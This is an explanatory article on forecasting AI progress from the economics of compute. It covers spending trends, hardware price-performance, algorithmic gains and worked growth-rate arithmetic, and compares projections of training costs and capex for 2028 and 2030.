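# Forecasting AI progress from the economics of compute

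## What is being forecast, and the chain from money to capability

Compute-based forecasting predicts progress in artificial intelligence from estimates of how much money companies will spend on computing hardware, how much computation a dollar will buy, and how AI systems improve with more computation. In this field, "compute" means computation as a resource that companies buy in bulk, like electricity.

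OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an early attempt to measure compute, lists new algorithms, data, and the compute available for training as the three drivers of AI progress. It focuses on compute because the other two are hard to track. Someone who knows which chips ran, and for how long, can usually estimate the amount of compute to within a factor of two or three. Compute also has a price, so a forecaster can ask who pays for it, how much they pay, and what they get.

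### From dollars to capability

The chain has three steps:

- spending × price-performance = compute
- compute × gain from better algorithms = effective compute
- effective compute → capability

The first two steps are multiplications. The arrow stands for a relation that has to be fitted to data, and it is the least certain part of the chain.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations it performs per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit a large set of examples. OpenAI estimated this total for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that was trained on two graphics chips for about five and a half days. Each chip was rated at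 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, but chips seldom reach their rated speed in practice, so OpenAI assumed a third of it. This gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, close to the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ found by directly counting the operations in the network's design.

Price-performance is computation per dollar of hardware, usually measured in FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that it can rise either because a new chip does more for the same money or because the same chip gets cheaper. The price is what the buyer pays, including the seller's profit, so price-performance can stall even while the engineering improves.

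"Spending" can also mean several things, because companies use compute for experiments and serving customers as well as for training. OpenAI considered the compute used to train a single model the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth of investment in compute hardware at roughly 2.5x a year over the last decade. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the cost of training is growing 3.5x a year. These figures are compatible because the first covers hardware investment generally and the second covers only training. Combining the growth rate from one with the starting level from the other will produce a plausible but wrong forecast.

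Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If researchers find a method that halves the compute needed, existing hardware can do what previously took twice as much hardware. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its training compute and the amount of data it was trained on. Typically, each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the error by a similar proportion. Genewein and colleagues regard scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple versions fail in some cases. The error usually measures something like how badly a model guesses the next word of a text, which isn't what customers pay for. Predicting from a lower error whether a model can do an accountant's job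 requires another, much looser relation.

### Growth-factor arithmetic

Nearly every calculation in this field relies on multiplying growth rates. Suppose a company doubles the budget for its largest training run every year. Each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation as the year before, and better algorithms make each FLOP 2.5 times as effective. The company's effective compute then grows sevenfold each year (2 × 1.4 × 2.5).

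The growth factors multiply, so training compute grows by 2 × 1.4 = 2.8x a year and effective compute by 2.8 × 2.5 = 7x. Adding the percentages instead (100% + 40% + 150% = 290%) would give growth of only 3.9x a year, and after five years the estimate of effective compute would be too low by a factor of about 19.

Because the growth factors multiply, their logarithms add. The natural logarithms of 2, 1.4 and 2.5 are 0.69, 0.34 and 0.92, which sum to 1.95, the natural logarithm of 7. Dividing each logarithm by that sum gives the factor's share of this company's growth, which is 36% for money, 17% for cheaper computation and 47% for algorithms.

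Something that grows by a factor of g each year takes t = ln N / ln g years to grow N-fold, because gᵗ = N. Its doubling time is therefore ln 2 / ln g years.

| Quantity (invented example) | Growth factor per year | Natural log | Doubling time | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2.0x | 0.69 | 12 months | 10.0 years |
| Price-performance | 1.4x | 0.34 | 25 months | 20.5 years |
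| Algorithms | 2.5x | 0.92 | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Training compute | 2.8x | 1.03 | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| Effective compute | 7.0x | 1.95 | 4.3 months | 3.5 years |

Published trends give growth as a yearly multiple, a doubling time, or a number of orders of magnitude (OOM), or powers of ten, per year. Epoch AI reports the growth of training compute for frontier language models since 2020 in all three forms, as 5x a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 OOM a year, which are equivalent. Multiplying growth rates also gives a quick check on published figures. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year, and 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, close to the 5x it reports for compute. The match is a little lucky, since the price-performance figure covers only the years since 2023.

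### Why not just extend the line?

A much simpler way to forecast AI is to plot the best models' scores on some test over time and extend the trend line. The usual measure is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months. Over a year or two, it is hard to make a better forecast than one that extends this trend.

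Extrapolating a trend line doesn't model the causes of the trend. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which itself starts from METR's trend, lists what a plain extrapolation leaves out. Growth in compute, labour and data may slow as companies run into limits on chip production, investment or energy, which would slow the trend, while AI systems that speed up AI research would accelerate it. A forecaster who models the chain from money to capability can change one input and work out how capability would change.

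Suppose the invented company's investors lose patience after two years and its budget stops growing. Effective compute then grows by 1.4 × 2.5 = 3.5x a year. The thousandfold increase takes 4.4 years instead of the 3.5 projected by the straight line. A millionfold increase takes 9.9 years instead of 7.1, so the same slowdown causes a longer delay for a more distant target.

Even this estimate may be too optimistic, because it assumes that algorithms will keep improving at the old pace, and researchers need compute to test their ideas. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, so that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they project that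 models will reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than the 2029 given by a straight-line extrapolation. They acknowledge that their assumption is contestable. It rules out the possibility that AI improves its own software without needing more hardware.

Unlike extending a benchmark line, the longer route requires an estimate for every link, and each estimate adds its own error. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5 (hardware), 2.5 (investment) and 3 (algorithms) to get 11.25x annual growth in effective compute, then round down to 10x. Over a decade, the rounding alone lowers the total by a factor of about three. They also cite an estimate of 6x for algorithms, and using it instead of 3x would make the ten-year total about a thousand times larger.

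Forecasts based on this chain can also miss changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models came from a new way of training and using models, and it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted them from a forecast of chip prices.

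### Where the method came from

The earliest forecasts estimated when a computer as powerful as a brain would be cheap. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) judged from his work on robot vision that a computer would need 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do what a retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. The biggest supercomputers of the day were already within a factor of a hundred of that. But he reasoned that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when real people are plentiful, so the date that mattered was when such power would cost about $1,000. He extended the trend in computing per dollar and arrived at the 2020s.

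Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted neurons, connections and signals instead, estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. He worried little about errors in the brain estimate because, by the formula above, a hundredfold error moves the date by only ln 100 / ln 2, or 6.6 years, if computing per dollar doubles every year. At 1.4x a year, the same error would move it by almost 14 years. His argument also included total spending. In the version from his later book, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs, a trillion dollars a year buys computation at 10¹⁷ operations per second per $1,000, which adds 10²⁶ operations per second of capacity each year. Kurzweil called the hardware necessary but not sufficient. The cost of training hardly figures in either man's estimate.

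OpenAI's 2018 post moved attention to training by showing that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. It had doubled every 3.4 months, whereas doubling every two years would have given only a 7x increase. Better hardware explained part of this growth, but more of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, split the trend into price-performance and spending. According to the summary in *Transformative AI and Compute*, he concluded that spending would hit a ceiling of 1% of US GDP within 3.5 to 10 years.

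Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, combined projections of the price of compute, willingness to spend and algorithmic progress, each changing exponentially before levelling off. She compared the result with estimates, mostly based on the brain, of the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI). Her median date for TAI was 2050. Later models, including Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, added feedback, in which AI that automates part of AI research speeds up further progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also includes compute and feedback. It estimates the training requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizon rather than from the brain, so the two routes now overlap considerably.

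### Three questions in one word

A "forecast" in this literature can answer any of three questions, and a forecaster can be right on one and badly wrong on another.

A compute forecast estimates how much compute there will be, in FLOP or chips. Forecasters can calculate it from spending and price-performance alone, and other people can check it against chip sales and data-centre construction.

Forecasting when a capability will arrive requires a compute threshold, an assumed amount of effective compute at which the capability becomes trainable. Nobody has measured such a threshold for anything as broad as human-level work. Cotra's median estimates for the family of hypotheses she weighted most heavily ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long a stretch of activity the system must learn from at a time. That range of seven orders of magnitude makes the arrival date uncertain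 by seven years if effective compute grows 10x a year, and by 48 years if growth falls to 1.4x a year.

Forecasting how fast a measure of capability will rise requires no threshold, only a relation between the growth of effective compute and the growth of the measure. While training compute was growing exponentially, METR's time horizon also grew exponentially, but the ECI has been rising linearly, even though both score much the same series of models. Whether progress is "steady" or "exponential" therefore depends partly on the measure, and a forecast of this kind means little until the forecaster has named one.

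## Forecasting how much will be spent on compute

Forecasters estimate future spending on compute in four ways. They extend the trend in training costs, set a ceiling on spending and project a path up to it, add up what companies have announced, or divide the growth of compute by the growth of price-performance and attribute the rest to growth in spending. Their estimates for 2030 range from a few billion dollars to several trillion. Much of that range comes from counting different kinds of spending, not from disagreement about the future.

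### Which spending

OpenAI's 2024 figures are convenient because the company owned very little hardware and rented its compute from cloud providers. According to press reports of documents for investors, it spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion on research. OpenAI had amortised the research figure, charging only part of the cost to 2024 and spreading the rest over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes a two-year schedule, so it doubles the research figure to $2 billion, for a total of about $6.8 billion. A three-year schedule would raise the total to $7.8 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. They probably also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

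The most expensive model of that period was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time) for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoint of each range gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

The estimate is rough, because the low ends of all three ranges give $130 million and the high ends give $1.2 billion. Even so, the central figure is only about 6% of OpenAI's compute bill.

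Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final runs of all the models it released in that period, or 9.6% of its $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute. The rest went on experiments, generating training data, and models it never released. They found that final runs also made up a minority of R&D compute spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, which had disclosed their R&D compute when they listed on the stock exchange. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP may differ because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

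"Spending on compute" at one company in one year can therefore mean $0.4 billion, $5 billion or $6.8 billion. A forecast that confuses the $0.4 billion figure with either of the others will be wrong by a factor of more than ten.

The ratios aren't stable. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while its next flagship model, GPT-5, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, serving customers took up to 44% of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. The later figure is a share of $8.95 billion, at least 66% of which went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold over the same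 year, so a company can sell far more and still put most of its compute into research.

Adding Amazon's capex to Anthropic's compute rent counts the same servers twice. Amazon buys chips and Anthropic rents them, so the two figures are largely the same spending recorded at different times.

### Extending the trend in training cost

A company that buys chips for a training run still has them when the run is over, and charging the full price to one model would overstate its cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, charge each model only for the value that its chips lose during the run. They assume that old chips lose value as fast as new chips improve, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip with 72% of its value after one year. The calculation has two steps:

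- value at start = purchase cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)
- amortised cost ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The purchase cost is per chip and includes a share of the servers and networking. The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the 0.32 (0.14 × ln 10) is the annual rate at which a chip is losing its value when the run starts. Energy is an additional cost.

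Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $800 million to acquire and that the training run cost $40 million. The twentyfold gap is plausible because the hardware loses only a small part of its value during the run. Suppose the chips had been available for two years before a three-month run, and that they depreciate at a continuous rate of 0.32 a year. The hardware would be worth $420 million at the start of the run and would lose about 8% of that, or $34 million, by the end. The purchase price is the right number for judging who can afford to compete, while the amortised cost is closer to the value used up in training the model.

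Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Amortised cost grew 2.4x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. As a check, they priced the same kind of runs at cloud rental rates, which roughly doubled the costs but gave almost the same growth, 2.5x a year. The choice of models affects the trend more. Google trains on its own chips, called TPUs, and the researchers had to guess their production cost. Without the TPU models, growth is 3.0x a year.

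Other estimates are higher too. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that training costs grew about 3.2x a year (0.5 orders of magnitude) in a broader set of models going back to 2009. Epoch AI's current dashboard gives 3.5x a year.

Cottier and colleagues extended their trend line only to 2027, when it reaches $1 billion. Forecasting further requires a recent starting point. The most expensive model in Epoch AI's table of training costs is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained for about $500 million. If costs grow 2.4x a year from there, the most expensive training run would cost $7 billion in mid-2028 and $40 billion in mid-2030. The confidence interval on the growth rate gives a range of $16 billion to $103 billion for the 2030 figure, and growth of 3.5x a year would make it $260 billion. Starting from GPT-4 and keeping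 growth at 2.4x gives $24 billion. The choice of starting model matters less than the growth rate, but people tend not to explain it.

### Setting a ceiling

Spending cannot grow exponentially forever, so some forecasters assume a limit. Cotra assumed that a training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, that this figure would double every two years until about 2040, and that it would eventually be capped at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. US GDP is now around $33 trillion, which puts the cap at around $330 billion for a single run.

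A cap of 1% of GDP has almost no effect on forecasts to 2028 or 2030. Starting from Grok 4's $500 million, spending that grows 2.4x a year reaches the cap of $330 billion at the end of 2032, and spending that grows 3.5x a year reaches it in the second half of 2030. On Cotra's path, spending reaches it in the early 2040s. That path is low in 2028 ($2.8 billion) and 2030 ($5.7 billion) because spending doubles only every two years.

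The right cap also depends on which spending is being forecast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all AI capex worldwide will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output and 3% of US GDP. A cap of 1% of US GDP is therefore already about three times too low for total AI investment, though a single training run still costs far less than that.

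What the richest firms can pay sets a tighter limit on spending. The usual measure is free cash flow, the cash a company has left after its running costs and capex. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the combined free cash flow of the four largest spenders (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, often called hyperscalers) fell to $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

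This is a limit on what the firms can fund by themselves, and they have already started to exceed it. Google's parent Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta is looking at $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The article also reports a Bank of America estimate for 2027 in which hyperscaler capex reaches as much as $1,163 billion and cash flow falls to about minus $163 billion. These figures imply that the hyperscalers could pay for about $1 trillion of capex from their own operations. Any spending above that depends on lenders and shareholders, and the shareholders have been uneasy. The four companies lost about $900 billion of market value in one day after their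 third-quarter results.

Past investment booms offer a third kind of ceiling. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared hyperscaler capex with two of them in a note summarised by Asianet Newsable. US residential investment peaked at 6.6% of GDP in 2005. The telecom boom of the late 1990s was much smaller, and hyperscaler capex, which was 1.4% of GDP in 2025, is on course to pass the telecom peak. Hyperscaler capex is also growing faster, by about 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year, compared with 0.5 at the fastest stage of the housing boom and 0.15 for telecoms.

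If the housing peak is the most that an economy will put into one kind of asset, the limit is about $2.2 trillion a year at today's GDP. Spending that grew 70% a year from the 2026 level would reach it around the start of 2029. But two booms are a small sample, and neither ended because it hit a known share of GDP. I would use the comparison, if at all, to estimate how fast spending could fall. Residential investment fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3% at the end of 2008.

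### Adding up what companies have announced

For the next year or so, the companies' own statements are the best evidence. In October 2026, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion on capex over the year, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. These add up to $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. By Fitzgerald's count, the four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Other tallies put the figure at $207 billion, probably because Fitzgerald includes finance leases, which are long rentals that work much like purchases.

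The four companies no longer account for all of the industry's spending. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a comparison on a German investor site, adds Oracle ($92.5 billion, for a financial year ending in May 2027), SpaceX ($86 billion), CoreWeave ($38 billion) and Nebius ($27 billion). This brings the total to about $970 billion, close to Epoch AI's $1 trillion for all AI capex. The match makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because the total includes non-AI spending, such as SpaceX's rockets and Amazon's warehouses, but leaves out China, and these errors partly offset each other.

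None of the four had given a number for 2027 by the end of October. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely, which would be growth of 37%. Bank of America's upper figure would mean growth of nearly 60% if it covers the same firms. SpaceX is an outlier. It plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays the Financial Times. Construction delays can also push spending into a later year than planned. Microsoft cut its 2026 figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

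AI developers publish longer-term projections, and OpenAI's have risen quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. In July, that figure was reportedly set to rise to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*), and a presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Stan warns that part of the increase may reflect a change in definition, since the February figure covered "compute" and the July presentation's figure covered computing power and infrastructure.

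These are totals for several years, and a forecaster needs a figure for each year. OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute in 2025 and, as Epoch AI reports, has committed to about $50 billion in 2026. If the projection covers 2026 to 2030 and spending grows by a constant factor g, then

50 × (1 + g + g² + g³ + g⁴) = 856,

which gives g ≈ 1.65. OpenAI would spend about $135 billion in 2028 and $366 billion in 2030. February's $600 billion gives g ≈ 1.45 and $221 billion in 2030. So a total that rose by 43% raises the last year by 66%.

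Either way, OpenAI plans for growth to fall from 3x in 2026 to well under 2x a year afterwards. Growth probably slows further towards the end of the plan, because a constant factor would put spending in 2030 at $366 billion, more than the $350 billion of revenue that the same presentation forecasts for that year. Most of this money must eventually come from revenue. OpenAI expects $105 billion of revenue in 2027 and still expects to burn $40 billion in cash that year, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

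Long-term contracts are harder to use for forecasting. Published totals for Anthropic's commitments include $518 billion (Reuters, in September), $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and $807 billion (MarketWatch). *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK) explains that the Reuters and MarketWatch figures rest on different documents and mix firm obligations with possible spending. Anthropic's filing splits its commitments into spending before the end of 2030 and spending from 2031 to 2045, but redacts the total. Without the payment schedule, nobody can turn such a total into a forecast for 2030. Google also disclosed $924 billion of future purchase commitments in October, several times its yearly capex.

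### Spending as a residual

The last method needs no financial data at all. Dividing the growth of compute by the growth of price-performance should leave the growth of spending. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a paper on whether small developers can catch up with large ones, take 5x a year for the training compute of the largest models, a trend that other researchers measured from 2010 to 2022. For hardware they take 1.4x a year, in line with Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years or so) and with the price-performance of the graphics chips used in AI research. Then

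5 ÷ 1.4 = 3.57x a year.

Any error in the estimate of price-performance growth causes an error in the spending estimate. If price-performance improved 1.2x a year, spending grew 4.17x a year, but if it improved 1.8x, spending grew 2.78x. These spending estimates differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 7.6 after five. Price-performance depends on what the chip maker charges, so a forecaster who mistakes a rise in profit margins for slow engineering will also get the spending estimate wrong.

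The method can also be circular. If a forecaster divides the 5x trend in compute by 1.4x growth in price-performance to get 3.57x growth in spending, then multiplies by 1.4x to project compute, the result is the original 5x trend. The calculation adds no information about spending or hardware. If the forecaster uses a different price-performance figure for the future, the compute projection changes even though there is no new evidence about spending.

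The residual also includes everything else that made compute grow. Cottier and colleagues measured spending growth directly at 2.4x a year. Multiplying that by 1.4x for hardware gives 3.4x a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 a year unexplained. Some of it may come from the different years and models in the two datasets, and some probably comes from number formats with fewer digits, which let a chip do more operations per second. Cottier and colleagues note that their hardware trend, measured at 32-bit precision, leaves out such one-time gains. Gundlach and colleagues only needed a rough growth rate for an argument about diminishing returns, and they say their conclusions hold under other reasonable choices, but 3.57x is much less reliable as a forecast of budgets.

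### What the methods imply for 2028 and 2030

The table compares the projections. The training-run costs start from Grok 4's $500 million in mid-2025, except in Cotra's projection. The capex figures assume $730 billion in 2026 and US GDP of $33 trillion.

| Method | What it measures | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's path towards a ceiling | One final training run | $3 billion | $6 billion |
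| Cost trend, 2.4x a year (2.0x–2.9x) | One final training run | $7 billion ($4–12 billion) | $40 billion ($16–103 billion) |
| Residual, 3.57x a year | One final training run | $23 billion | $290 billion |
| OpenAI's July projection, at constant growth | All compute of one company | $135 billion | $366 billion |
| Consensus forecasts, levelling off at 3% of GDP | Hyperscaler capex | $1 trillion | $1 trillion, if the plateau lasts |
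| 70% growth a year | Capex of the four largest firms | $2.1 trillion | $6.1 trillion |

GPT-4.5 took 6% of OpenAI's compute bill in 2024. Applying that share to OpenAI's projection gives a training run of $8 billion in 2028 and $22 billion in 2030, both within the interval of the 2.4x trend. This agreement is only weak evidence, because the 6% comes from one company in one year. The projection is still evidence against the residual, since a $290 billion run would take four-fifths of OpenAI's planned compute spending in 2030 and leave a fifth for experiments and customers combined. The dashboard's 3.5x has the same problem by 2030.

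Forecasters of total capex disagree about whether growth will stop. Hyperscaler capex has grown about 70% a year, and four more years at that rate would take it to about 18% of today's US GDP, nearly three times the share that housing investment reached at the peak of the housing boom. In the consensus forecasts that Slok cites, it reaches 3.1% of GDP in 2027 and stays around 3% until 2029, so after 2027 it grows only about as fast as the economy. Analysts often forecast a plateau too early, and the companies raised their 2026 plans by about $90 billion during the year. But 70% annual growth to 2030 would require trillions of dollars from outside investors, and forecasters who assume it should say who those investors would be.

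Leading developers can keep growing for a while after the industry slows by taking a larger share of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. OpenAI's projection seems to rely on a similar increase in share. Its $50 billion compute bill for 2026 equals 5% of that year's AI capex, and the $366 billion it projects for 2030 would equal 37% if capex levels off at $1 trillion.

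Once developers can no longer take a larger share of the industry's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's total. Epoch AI calculates that growth of 4x a year would then require capex to more than double annually, even with chips getting cheaper. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, a quarter of US GDP. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, a forecast should have the growth rate of developers' spending fall towards that of total capex around the end of the decade.

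## Forecasting how fast compute gets cheaper

If growth in spending slows around 2030, most of the later growth in compute will have to come from getting more compute per dollar. Most published estimates put that gain between 1.2x and 1.5x a year, which compounds to between 6x and 58x over ten years. These rates are for raw computation. The price of a given level of AI performance falls faster, by 5x to 10x a year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), because better algorithms and market forces also lower it.

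### Choosing a price and a performance

Forecasters can calculate FLOP/s per dollar from different prices and speeds. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, uses the purchase price of a GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip that does most AI work.

Most AI chips have no single list price, so researchers estimate what buyers paid. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 chip alone cost $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. With a share of the servers and networking, it costs $24,000 to $48,000, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Hourly rental prices also cover electricity, the building and the cloud provider's profit. For chips that are only available to rent, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates a price from Google Cloud's hourly prices by assuming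 a 40% profit margin.

The price has to cover the same things as the spending figure it is combined with. A billion dollars buys 38,000 H100s at $26,000 each, but only 21,000 at $48,000. A forecaster who divides a data-centre budget by the price of bare chips will greatly overestimate how much compute it buys.

Training runs typically achieve 20–70% of a chip's peak speed, depending on the size of the model and how engineers split the work between chips. The peak may also be rising faster than the speed users get. In the 2023 study, Epoch AI found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and the rate at which chips can read from memory doubled about every four years. Unless software compensates, chips will spend more time idle while data loads.

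The number format makes the largest difference. Computers traditionally store each number in 32 bits, but AI models still work with 16, 8 or even 4. The H100 runs about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 32, and about 30 times as fast at 8, partly because Nvidia designed circuits specially for the shorter formats. Across many chips, the average speedup from moving to 16 bits was about 8x, as much as seven years of ordinary improvement at 32 bits. Each switch to a shorter format gives this kind of gain only once, and there is little room to go below 4 bits.

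To compare number formats, Epoch AI now multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. The table uses Epoch's data for the H100, which became available in September 2022, and the GB200, a chip from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, that first sold about 2.2 years later, in late 2024. The 8-bit and 4-bit rows are based on the assumption that halving the bits doubles the GB200's speed.

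| How the two chips are compared | Gain per dollar | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Early price of each chip, 2025 dollars, operations × bits | 2.15x | 1.42x |
| The same, without adjusting for inflation | 2.03x | 1.38x |
| The same as the first row, but with the H100 at its late-2024 price | 1.91x | 1.34x |
| The same as the first row, but achieving 40% of peak on the H100 and 30% on the GB200 (invented figures) | 1.61x | 1.24x |
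| 16-bit operations on the H100, 8-bit on the GB200 | 4.3x | 1.94x |
| 16-bit operations on the H100, 4-bit on the GB200 | 8.6x | 2.66x |

The mistake in the third row is easy to make. Someone who compares two chips on sale today and divides by the difference in their ages is using a discounted price for the old chip, and so underestimates progress.

Comparing the H100 with Google's TPU v6e, which entered service in 2024, gives growth in compute per dollar of 2.8x a year. Much of that growth comes from the TPU's lower price, because Google pays only its manufacturing partners, while an H100 buyer also pays Nvidia's profit.

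### The main series

Grace (2017), for AI Impacts, checked whether computing was still getting cheaper at its usual pace. A tenfold fall in price had taken about four years (1.8x a year) over the previous couple of decades, but it now took about twelve (1.2x a year) according to her two best sources, GPU specifications from Wikipedia and a collection of benchmark results. She called the data "a real mess" and warned that errors could be larger than several years of progress. A 2019 follow-up by AI Impacts found that GPU computing was getting cheaper by 1.17x a year at 32 bits, but by 1.47x for a 16-bit operation that combines multiplying and adding.

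Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, objected that the 1.47x estimate rested on nine data points. They merged two datasets to get 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of 32-bit speed per dollar. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, which means it grew 1.33x a year. For the 26 GPUs that AI researchers had used, it doubled every 2.07 years. They suspected that part of this faster rate came from researchers moving to better GPUs over time, and recommended a doubling time of about 2.5 years, the same as Cotra had assumed.

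Later estimates from the same institute were close to these. Rahman (2024) estimates that performance per dollar improves by around 30% each year. In the 2025 projection of model counts, dividing performance growth of 1.4x by chip price growth of 1.0x to 1.2x gives 1.3x.

The latest series uses a different method. Epoch AI divides the total performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, so a popular chip counts for more than a rare one. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, this average performance per dollar grew 1.49x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.36x to 1.66x.

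| Source | Chips | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Grace | GPUs and benchmarked processors, recent years to 2017 | 1.2x |
| AI Impacts, 2019 | GPUs, 32-bit | 1.17x |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021, 32-bit | 1.33x |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in AI research, 32-bit | 1.40x |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | The best-value GPU of each month, 32-bit | 1.26x |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips, 32-bit | 1.39x |
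| Rahman, 2024 | AI chips | 1.3x |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Leading AI chip with server and networking (projection) | 1.3x |
| Epoch AI, latest | All AI chips sold, 2023–2025, operations × bits | 1.49x |

The new figure doesn't show that progress has sped up since 2022. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. A trend that starts in a flat period and ends just after a jump will look steep. The fitted line is also steeper than the overall change in the average, which rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar in eleven quarters, or 1.40x a year.

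Average computation per dollar also depends on which chips people buy. Weighted by spending, the average in the published figures fell by about 6% between the first and third quarters of 2023, even though no individual chip became worse value. Buyers had shifted their spending towards the H100, which rose from 48% to 70% of the total, and away from chips that offered more computation per dollar.

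For a forecast of several years, 1.4x is a reasonable central rate for chips, and 1.3x is safer for whole systems. The chip rate matches both the long 32-bit record for AI GPUs and the overall change in the latest series.

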